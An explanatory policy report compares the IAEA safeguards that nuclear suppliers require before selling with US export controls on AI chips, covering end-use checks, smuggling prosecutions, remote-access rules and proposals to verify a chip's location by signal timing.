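# IAEA safeguards as a condition of nuclear supply, and proposals to verify where exported AI chips are

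## How nuclear suppliers make international inspection a condition of sale

Export controls are government rules on which goods companies may sell abroad, and to whom. A company that wants to sell a controlled item applies for a licence, naming the buyer and the intended use. Licensing officials can check the buyer's history and read the contract, but they still have to judge whether the buyer will keep its promise. After delivery, the supplier usually no longer knows where the item is or how it is used. The buyer may divert it, meaning move it to a user, use or country that the export rules do not allow. Exporters of machine tools and missile parts have had this problem for decades, and exporters of AI chips now have it too.

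The main nuclear supplier governments have agreed to sell nuclear material and equipment only to states that accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that reports to the United Nations. This makes inspection a condition of supply, meaning a requirement that a buyer, or the buyer's government, must accept before a supplier will export a controlled item. The rule applies to every buyer except the five states that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China.

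### From a treaty clause to a rule about whole countries

The NPT came into force in 1970. In Article III.2, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), its members agree not to supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or processing it, unless the material comes under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting checks, inspections and monitoring that the IAEA uses to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

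The clause is binding, but it does not specify which pumps and vessels count as "especially designed or prepared". A group of exporting governments called the Zangger Committee drew up a first list between 1971 and 1974. Its work mattered most for buyers outside the treaty, which, as the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* points out, might have accepted no other non-proliferation obligation.

In 1974 India, which had never joined the NPT, set off a nuclear explosive containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded the next year by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 member governments. In its slides for the NPT review conference of May 2026, the group attributes its founding to "a nuclear explosion" (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). In January 1978 fifteen governments, including the United States and the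 Soviet Union, sent the IAEA a common set of guidelines with a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers the requirement for safeguards. The list includes uranium, plutonium, reactors, heavy water, and plants and parts for enrichment (raising the share of the fissile isotope uranium-235) and for reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used fuel).

The 1978 guidelines required safeguards only on what a state imported and on what it made with those imports, because the suppliers could not agree to ask for more. A buyer could accept inspections at an imported reactor and still run a home-built plant without them. That same year, the United States changed its own export law to require full-scope safeguards, which cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state imported it. The group as a whole did not adopt this requirement until 1992.

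### The rule, paragraph by paragraph

The main condition in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's current *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) is paragraph 4(a), under which suppliers should transfer trigger list items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only when that state "has brought into force" a full-scope agreement with the IAEA. A signature or a plan to negotiate is not enough. The buyer's government must also give formal assurances for two cases. If the agreement ends, the buyer will conclude another one covering at least the supplied items and whatever it has made with them. If the IAEA decides that it can no longer apply safeguards, buyer and supplier should work out their own verification measures, and if the buyer rejects those, it should return the items at the supplier's request. These assurances appear to have been added later, since a note that the IAEA published with the eighth revision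 of the guidelines in 2006 records new wording in 4(a) on when a supplier should authorise a transfer.

Paragraph 4(a) has two exceptions. Paragraph 4(b) allows a sale to a state without full-scope safeguards in "exceptional cases", where the items are essential to the safe operation of an existing facility that is itself under safeguards. Russia relied on it in 2001 to send fuel to India's Tarapur power station, over the objections of most other members. Paragraph 4(c) exempts contracts made before 3 April 1992 or, for a state that joined later, before it joined. China, which joined in 2004, has built reactors in Pakistan, arguing that they fall under an agreement older than its membership.

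Enrichment and reprocessing plants face stricter conditions because either can produce the explosive material for a bomb. Under paragraph 6(a), the buyer must be an NPT member in full compliance and must not be the subject of an open IAEA finding that it has seriously breached its safeguards agreement. Paragraph 6(c) also requires the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access so that it can look for undeclared activity. A regional accounting arrangement can temporarily take the protocol's place, which suits Argentina and Brazil because they inspect each other through a joint agency. *New Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines for the export of sensitive technologies* (2011) describes these tests as the key amendment in that year's revision. For enrichment plants, paragraph 7 adds that suppliers should seek a binding promise that the plant will never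 enrich uranium beyond 20%, and should try to design it so that it cannot.

Paragraph 9 requires the first buyer to assure the supplier that any later recipient will give the same assurances the first buyer gave. This also applies to resale of trigger list items that come out of a supplied facility or that the buyer makes with the help of supplied technology. The original supplier must consent to resale of the most sensitive goods, and to any resale from a state that does not itself require full-scope safeguards. The group's public explainer, *How does the NSG achieve its aims through the Guidelines?*, describes prior consent as a general requirement for resale to a third country, which is broader than what the guidelines require.

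If the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors finds a state in non-compliance, or decides that the IAEA cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted there, paragraph 17(e) provides for an extraordinary meeting of the suppliers within one month. The members "support the suspension" of transfers in such a case, but the paragraph leaves the decision to national governments or the UN Security Council. A supplier can therefore keep selling without breaking any of the group's rules.

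The guidelines use "should" almost throughout. They are political commitments, and no court can enforce them. They gain legal force only when each member writes them into its own licensing rules and penalties, as paragraph 11 recommends. Any change needs unanimous consent, which makes the rule equally hard to weaken or repair.

With the exceptions set aside, a full condition of supply on the nuclear pattern has five elements:

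- Prior acceptance: the government of the receiving state, and not merely the purchasing company, agrees to inspection before the first item ships.
- Coverage: inspection extends to all the state's peaceful nuclear material, including what it produces at home.
- An independent verifier: an international body does the checking, so neither the seller nor the buyer marks its own work.
- Assurances that follow the item: resale carries the same obligations along, and so do products made with the item.
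- An agreed response to a breach: the suppliers have settled in advance when they will meet and what they may withhold.

The requirement that buyers accept safeguards before a sale is stronger than the agreed response to a breach, which mostly commits suppliers to talk. A licensing official can look up whether a buyer has accepted safeguards, so the test is close to yes-or-no.

### What the inspectors do

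The condition is worth only as much as the inspections behind it, and most of those are a form of bookkeeping. A state with full-scope safeguards measures its nuclear material and reports every receipt, shipment and change of form to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's own records, count and weigh containers, take samples, and measure radiation to confirm that a drum holds what its label claims. For each accounting period they strike a balance:

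material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of nuclear material, receives 40 kg, ships 30 kg and has 109 kg at the end. One kilogram is missing. Some discrepancy is normal in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because scales and samples are imperfect and material clings to pipes. Inspectors have to decide whether the gap is larger than measurement error can explain.

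Inspectors put seals on containers and cameras in storage halls so that they don't have to re-measure everything at every visit. If the seal is intact and the footage shows that nobody moved the container, the previous measurement still holds. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. If there is a gap in the record, inspectors have to measure again from the start. They also walk through facilities to confirm that the layout matches the design the state declared.

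How closely inspectors look depends on two numbers, the significant quantity and the timeliness goal. Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* describes the objective as timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. A significant quantity is the approximate amount at which one can no longer rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg for plutonium and at 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20% or more). The timeliness goal is the time within which inspectors should detect a diversion, and it depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. The goal is one month for separated plutonium and fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for used reactor fuel,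 and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

All this applies to material the state has declared. The IAEA relies mainly on the Additional Protocol to find anything undeclared. The IAEA's Board approved the protocol's model text in 1997, after Iraq was found to have run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared and inspected facilities.

Safeguards now reach nearly every country. By 30 June 2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, and 144 of them also had Additional Protocols. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 field activities, and over 1,300 facilities were under safeguards. According to the IAEA, it reached a conclusion for 175 of the 190 states where it worked that year. The other 15 had outdated versions of a protocol meant for countries with little nuclear material.

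The IAEA's conclusions vary in strength. In a June 2026 statement to the Board, the EU counted 75 states for which the IAEA had drawn its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. Another 63 had both a full-scope agreement and a protocol in force, but the IAEA was still evaluating them. Paragraph 4(a) does not distinguish between these groups, and a state can qualify to buy a reactor with a full-scope agreement alone, while the IAEA cannot give credible assurance that the state has no hidden plant.

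### India: an exemption from coverage

India has nuclear weapons, remains outside the NPT and keeps its military facilities closed to inspectors, so from 1992 it could buy almost nothing on the trigger list. In September 2008, after a long American campaign, the NSG agreed by consensus to let its members sell to India. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted and then gave way. The exemption lifts the full-scope requirement for items sent to Indian civil facilities under IAEA safeguards. The other guidelines still apply, including the restraints on enrichment and reprocessing. India had pledged to separate its civil plants from its military ones, open the civil ones to inspectors, sign an Additional Protocol and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

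India is exempt from the coverage condition, but the other conditions still apply, to some extent, at the facilities it has put forward for safeguards. Without full coverage, the IAEA can draw conclusions only about the items under safeguards. For 2024, it concluded that those items had stayed in peaceful use in India, Israel and Pakistan, the three states with safeguards on specific items only.

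Supporters of the exemption argued that India would never give up its weapons to satisfy a supplier, so the choice was between inspectors at some Indian reactors and inspectors at very few. They also pointed to India's record of not passing nuclear technology to others. Critics answered that the group was rewarding the country whose test had prompted the group's creation, and that other states outside the treaty would ask for the same terms, as Pakistan soon did. They also objected that India, which has limited uranium of its own, could run its civil reactors on imported fuel and free more of its domestic uranium for weapons, while inspectors at those reactors would still find all the imported fuel accounted for. It is hard to establish from outside whether India has done this, but the objection holds either way, because checks on imported items alone cannot detect such substitution, and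 the suppliers had adopted full-scope safeguards to deal with that kind of gap.

The exemption does not lapse automatically if India tests another nuclear device. Instead, the group's members would consult under what is now paragraph 17.

### Iran: inspectors without access

Iran is an NPT member and has had a full-scope safeguards agreement since 1974, so it formally met the basic condition of supply for decades. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared material and activities, and said the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law.

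The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the Board dated 4 June 2026, puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60% at 440.9 kg on the day the attacks began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the small remainder is an estimate. Weapons-grade uranium is around 90%, and most of the work of getting there is already done at 60%. The conversion into significant quantities is simple:

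440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 264.5 kg of uranium-235

264.5 kg ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

Because the enrichment is "up to" 60%, this figure is an upper limit. It is consistent with IAEA director general Rafael Grossi's warning that the stock could be enough for as many as 10 bombs if Iran decided to build them. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) noted that the IAEA should normally verify such material every month. By mid-November 2026, seventeen months had passed.

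In November 2025, Grossi told the Board that inspectors were back in Iran and had visited many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). Iran then ended the agreement that had allowed those visits, and in February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again. Since then, inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, most recently on 12–15 September. Elsewhere, the IAEA has relied on commercial satellite images. These showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the 60% material, but the IAEA cannot tell what the vehicles carried. It also does not know where Iran's newest enrichment plant is. Iran declared that plant in June 2025, and inspectors were to visit it on the day the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

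Iran and four Western governments disagree about who is to blame for the missing inspections. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied in a joint statement, published by the UK government as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that the IAEA itself sees no technical or safety reason to stay away. The attacks did interrupt the inspections, but Iran has also withheld reports about undamaged facilities, which it could send without giving inspectors access to the bombed sites.

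This is plainly a failure of inspection, but much less clearly a failure of the supply rule. Iran enriched the uranium in its own plants, with centrifuges descended from designs it had bought through the black-market network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. No supplier government licensed those purchases, so no condition of supply applied to them. Inspectors still get into Bushehr, which Russia built and fuels. Full-scope coverage was also useful before June 2025. If Iran's agreement had covered only imported items, inspectors would have had no general right to enter its home-built enrichment plants and would not have measured the 432.9 kg.

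The Board's two findings of 12 June 2025 match, almost word for word, the two events that should bring the NSG together within a month under paragraph 17(e), but it is unclear whether the group met. On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, as ABC News reported in *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The 2006 referral had led to several rounds of sanctions. This time the Arms Control Association, in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), thought action unlikely because Russia and China voted against the referral and hold vetoes on the council. When the four Western governments pressed Iran again on 19 November, inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites, as Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

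A threat to stop deliveries is strongest against a state that still needs them. Iran needs Russian fuel for its Bushehr reactor, but Russia opposed the referral. Stopping deliveries also would not take away the uranium that Iran has already enriched itself.

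## What happens to an AI chip after export: end-use checks and smuggling

The United States uses export licences to control sales of AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. Its officials later visit a small share of the buyers. No rule like the nuclear suppliers' paragraph 4(a) requires a buyer's government to accept inspectors before the first shipment.

### Which sales need a licence

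The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses and polices exports of AI chips, decides which chips to control mainly by their computing power. Its measure, total processing performance, is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100, a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022, manages about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

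1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The main threshold has been 4,800 since October 2023, so the H100 is well above it.

Under the rules in force in December 2026, an exporter needs a licence to send such a chip to China, Russia or any other country that the US government lists on arms-embargo, missile or national security grounds, a group that includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil on 19 November 2026 because of their "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". A buyer in those five countries is exempt if it or its parent company is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. An ordinary sale to a German or Japanese firm needs no licence, but an exporter needs one for any destination if the recipient belongs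 to a company headquartered in Macau, China or another arms-embargoed country, or if the exporter knows that the chip will go into a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing to such a company.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a close relative of the H100, to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The next month BIS began to review licence applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). An H200 in Shenzhen is therefore no longer proof of smuggling, and somebody has to check whether that particular chip had a licence.

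### From the factory to the data centre

Nvidia designs its chips, and a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, makes them. The chips then go to a server maker such as Super Micro Computer or Dell, which typically builds eight of them into one machine. The server maker may sell the machine to a distributor, who sells it to a data-centre operator. The operator may then rent out the computing to customers in other countries. Several companies can therefore stand between Nvidia and the chip's user. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described this difficulty to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

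BIS learns most when a sale needs a licence, because it has an application to examine. If no licence is needed but the server ships from the United States, the exporter still files a customs record listing the contents, the value and a named recipient. A server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in a third country may not create even that record in the United States, although American rules still apply to it.

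Officials lose sight of most machines after they reach the first foreign recipient. Moving a server to another country, or to another user in the same country, can still require a new licence, but the owner has no general duty to report that the server remains where it was delivered. After delivery, BIS depends on its own visits, the owner's records, and whatever the manufacturer notices.

### What an end-use check can do

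Officials visit buyers to carry out end-use checks. In a pre-licence check, they visit a prospective buyer to see whether the company is genuine and a plausible user of the goods. In a post-shipment verification, they visit after delivery to confirm that the item is where it should be and that the buyer is using it as declared.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed over 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries, across all controlled goods, in the fiscal year ending September 2024. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives a total of 1,840 checks in 73 countries, of which 1,786 came after shipment and only 54 before a licence decision. BIS handled about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, or roughly 565 for every pre-licence visit, so it vets buyers almost entirely through paperwork.

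BIS had about a dozen export control officers abroad in 2025. They carried out about 88% of the end-use checks, or around 1,620. That is some 135 each, or two or three a week, and each officer may cover several countries. Congress raised BIS's budget from $191 million in fiscal 2025 to $235 million in fiscal 2026, though the administration had asked for $303 million. BIS reports a "major ramp-up" of enforcement staff during 2026.

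These totals aren't directly comparable with the IAEA's somewhat larger count of about 3,000 field activities in 2024. The IAEA returns to the same facilities year after year and compares what it finds with the state's own inventory. A BIS check usually concerns one buyer and particular goods, and BIS doesn't have to return. The BIS total also covers everything from firearms to aircraft parts, with no separate figure for AI chips, so BIS could do more checks than the IAEA and still not know where most exported chips are.

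A state with a safeguards agreement has accepted inspections in advance, whereas BIS has to ask permission for each check. An American officer has no right to enter a data centre in Johor unless the company and the host government agree, and officials from that government often come along. In China, the Ministry of Commerce decides whether a check can go ahead.

Under a policy dating from October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can put a buyer on its Unverified List if the host government has prevented an end-use check for 60 days. Exporters can then no longer use licence exceptions for that buyer, and must get a signed statement from it before shipping even goods that need no licence. After another 60 days without a check, BIS can move the buyer to the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to sell companies on that list the goods that BIS specifies, and BIS refuses most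 applications for one.

China began to allow more checks after BIS introduced the policy, so the threat of being listed has some force. It works best on an established firm that expects to keep buying American goods. A trading company set up to make one large purchase loses little by being listed, since its owners can register another under a new name.

### Three cases

In November 2026, the Justice and Commerce Departments said in a joint statement that six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration had 17 defendants (Department of Justice, 2026). The alleged smuggling was worth billions of dollars.

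Most of that comes from one case. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people associated with Super Micro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a former manager of its Taiwan business; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors accuse them of conspiring to divert servers worth about $2.5 billion to China without licences. The servers allegedly went to a company in Southeast Asia that posed as the customer and passed them on.

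According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers on a visit in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the working machines had already gone to China. They also cite a December 2025 recording of Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the evening before a Commerce Department inspection. Nuclear inspectors measure the radiation from a drum because a label proves little about the contents. If the prosecutors are right, server inspectors need an equivalent test, such as switching on each machine and identifying the chips inside.

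Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The four counts include conspiracies to break export controls and to smuggle goods. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and Chang remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

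In a Houston case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, using paperwork that misdescribed the goods and hid the real recipients. Investigators traced more than $50 million in payments to Hsu and Hao Global back to China. In a related prosecution, the government alleges that workers at an American warehouse replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, Sandkyan. An end-use check abroad would have helped little, because the deception started before the goods left the United States.

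Nobody had charged Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, with anything by 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). The New York Times reported in 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products, and US officials have been examining whether some of them ended up in China. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers made an on-site check and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month. The Justice Department then took over with a criminal investigation.

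Huang told the senators that Nvidia made its decision after inspecting Megaspeed's data centres. According to Mollman, he said Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let the inspectors examine some of the equipment. That is suspicious, but it does not show where any chip went, and Huang still believes that Megaspeed diverted none.

No formal order seems to have stopped the sales between the start of the investigation and June 2025. Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, and Nvidia says it never received an "is informed" letter. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) describes these letters as the formal way for BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence to ship to a specific customer. Officials who had suspicions let the trade continue until the seller ended it, though investigators sometimes have good reasons not to alert a suspect. The Senate committee's chairman, Tim Scott,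 has asked the Commerce Department for a list of all "is informed" letters since January 2025. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee has also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### How many chips reach China this way

Prosecutions give at best a minimum for the number of chips smuggled, since they include only the schemes that somebody noticed. Grunewald and Fist (2025) made the best-known estimate of the total in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The often quoted figure of 140,000 is their median, meaning they thought the true number was as likely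 to be below it as above.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Grunewald and Fist worked from indirect public evidence, such as press reports of particular deals, and had to make assumptions about how much smuggling goes unreported. Their estimate depends heavily on those assumptions, which is why the top of the range is more than ten times the bottom. The estimate supports the claim that more than a small number of chips were smuggled in 2024. It can't show whether enforcement has improved since then, because either a large fall or a large rise in smuggling would fit within the range.

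The Super Micro case offers a rough comparison. If an eight-chip server costs $300,000 to $500,000, $2.5 billion buys 5,000 to 8,300 servers, or about 40,000 to 67,000 chips. If the prosecutors' quantity is even roughly right, the lowest end of the estimated range is hard to believe. The comparison does not confirm the estimate, because the alleged scheme ran for more than a year and the charges against two of the three defendants are unproven.

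Nvidia long disputed that its chips were being smuggled. In May 2025 Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and pointed out that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighs nearly two tons. The weight was a weak argument, because smugglers of this kind use freight companies and false paperwork, and a single eight-chip server is far lighter than the system Huang cited.

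On 1 December 2026 House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some chips had been diverted to China. Two days later, Huang told the Senate committee in public, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of having misled investors and the public. Huang replied that he had not lied, because he had believed at the time that Megaspeed was not diverting chips, and he maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold to a diverter. Nvidia and its critics now agree that smuggling occurs, but they still disagree about what Nvidia knew. Huang's admission does not show how many chips were smuggled.

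### Getting the computing power without smuggling

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without bringing them into China. It can buy them through a subsidiary abroad or rent time on someone else's chips. Neither is smuggling in the ordinary sense, and whether each was legal has depended on the date and on whose reading of the rules one accepts.

The problem with Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries goes back to the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule required a licence for sales to Chinese firms operating overseas. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and according to FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), the Commerce Department did not make clear whether the licence requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026 the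 department issued guidance that such sales do need a licence, but it let companies keep using chips they had already bought.

FDD, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, concluded that American firms had sold chips illicitly for over a year. The guidance does not fully support that conclusion, since it shows only that the department thought the rule needed restating. FDD also concedes that the number of chips is unclear. Orders to Southeast Asia surged, but data-centre construction there was booming anyway. A seller from that period could reasonably say that the rules were confusing, though BIS now describes the licence requirement for Chinese-owned firms as an existing control.

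Remote access is harder to police. An engineer in Shanghai can train a model on servers in Malaysia over an ordinary internet connection without any hardware crossing a border, so an inspector who visited the data centre would find every machine in its place.

The November 2026 rule is the first to impose a licence requirement on this trade directly. (In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it.) It applies when a data centre gives companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis. In terms of the H100:

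12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Data centres that share work over a network count as one for this purpose. The rule also applies to later changes, so an operator who bought chips for a German customer needs a licence before switching more than that amount to a Chinese customer. Operators who already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

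A limit of 760 chips is low compared with the size of the clusters that train the largest models, so the rule should catch a Chinese developer who rents one big installation. It may not catch a developer who rents 700 chips from each of several unrelated operators, since the operators' data centres may not be linked. Each operator also has to find out who ultimately owns its customers, and a shell company can hide that from a cloud provider as easily as from a distributor. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of adding up sites as points for companies to raise before comments close on 19 January 2027. The firm also calls some of the government's statements about the legality of earlier remote access "contestable", so disputes over past deals may end up in court.

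BIS has warned governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. Malaysia reacted quickly. Its government said on 18 November that its data centres must comply with the American rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Like the nuclear rule, the warning puts pressure on states as well as companies, but it applies after the sale and does not require the host government to let inspectors in.

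## How a chip's location can be verified, and what the result proves

Host governments do not have to let American inspectors in, so researchers have looked for ways to check where a chip is without entering the building. Location verification means confirming where a chip is after export, by software or by physical inspection. Most of the recent debate concerns one software method, ping-based (or delay-based) location verification. A server at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message and times its signed reply, which puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

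### How the timing works

An advanced AI chip carries a secret key, a long number that the manufacturer stores in the hardware and that should never leave it. The chip signs messages with the key by attaching a code that nobody without the key could produce. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code.

In a location check, the landmark server sends the chip a new random number, so that no one can reuse an old reply. The chip signs the number and returns it. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and records how long the exchange took.

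A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond. It has to travel both ways, so the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Take a chip whose owner has declared it to be in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Suppose it answers a landmark server in Singapore in 5 milliseconds:

200 km per ms × 5 ms ÷ 2 = 500 km

No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. At that speed, the chip could be at most 750 km away. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds by fibre and more than 13 at the speed of light in a vacuum. Whichever speed officials assume, the chip is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland, which is farther away.

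Officials can't conclude that the chip is in Johor, though, because Kuala Lumpur and a large part of Sumatra are also within 500 km of Singapore. As Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, put it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, officials "can rule out that the chip is further away".

Real replies take longer than the minimum because the chip needs time to sign, network traffic causes queues, and cables do not run straight. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), which worked out the method for export controls, gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travels 11,050 km to reach a point about 7,500 km away. These delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

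A fast reply is therefore evidence that the chip is close to the landmark server. A slow reply could come from a smuggled chip or from one that is where it should be but has a poor connection. Brass and Aarne found that messages took about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and about 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is roughly nine times as far away. A missing reply is no more informative, since the owner may have switched the machine off or put it behind a firewall. A slow or missing reply gives officials a reason to investigate but does not prove diversion.

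Brass and Aarne also give an example with measured times. A signal from a chip in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds to reach a landmark server in Osaka, one way. At the speed of signals in fibre, the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka, which excludes Shanghai. A signal from a chip in Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km. A circle of that radius around Osaka contains both Japan and much of China, so officials would have to investigate.

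If the calculation assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit for the Tokyo chip grows to about 1,400 km. Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the chip would fail this stricter test even though it is in Tokyo. Brass and Aarne tried the stricter limit on real connections and judged that it might fail to clear properly located chips more than half the time. The obvious remedy is to add a landmark server in Tokyo, so the system's accuracy and cost both depend heavily on the number of landmark servers.

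### From one timing to a worldwide system

A follow-up document, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven professors and describes how operators would handle connections that add unnecessary delay. The landmark servers first send messages to one another. Since the operators know the distances between these servers, they can work out how delay relates to distance in each region. Each landmark server then times the chip about 20 times and keeps the fastest result, which contains the least unnecessary delay. Each server's result gives a circle, and the chip should be where the circles overlap. If the location looks wrong, the operators repeat the test over hours or days and flag the chip only if the problem persists.

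This calibration makes the circles smaller but weakens the guarantee. The operators would set the distance limit so that about 95% of their own measurements fall inside it. Because that limit reflects how networks usually behave, it has exceptions, unlike a limit based on the speed of light.

Brass and Aarne point out that confirming a chip is outside a restricted country is much easier than finding a chip that could be anywhere. North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe are far from China and Russia, so several landmark servers in each would probably be enough. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia would need about one for every large city or subregion. They estimate that several dozen servers at most would be needed worldwide.

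The follow-up document reports that researchers have located computers to within about 100 km in Europe, using 80 landmark servers, and with similar precision in the United States, using 450. An error of 100 km would not matter in Johor, but it would in Gdańsk, which is about that far from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. These results come from regions with good networks, and the document acknowledges that someone still has to test the accuracy in the countries where the chips are supposed to be.

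IAPS's estimates of the cost have risen. In 2024 Brass and Aarne thought that under $1 million would set up the system and run it for several years. By 2026 the estimate was under $1 million for the new firmware alone (the low-level software that a manufacturer installs on a chip), plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers, according to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. The yearly figure corresponds to 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each:

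100 × $25,000 = $2.5 million

500 × $25,000 = $12.5 million

Even the higher figure is small compared with the trade being monitored. It would cover the price of a few dozen eight-chip servers, while the Super Micro indictment alone concerns thousands. But the estimate includes only the cost of producing the timings. Paying people to investigate chips that fail the location check would add to it.

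### How the other methods compare

GPS can locate a device to within 3 to 100 metres, far more precisely than any ping. But its signals do not reliably reach the inside of a data centre, and a chip using GPS would report its own position from unencrypted signals that someone else can imitate. With a ping, the landmark server measures the response time itself.

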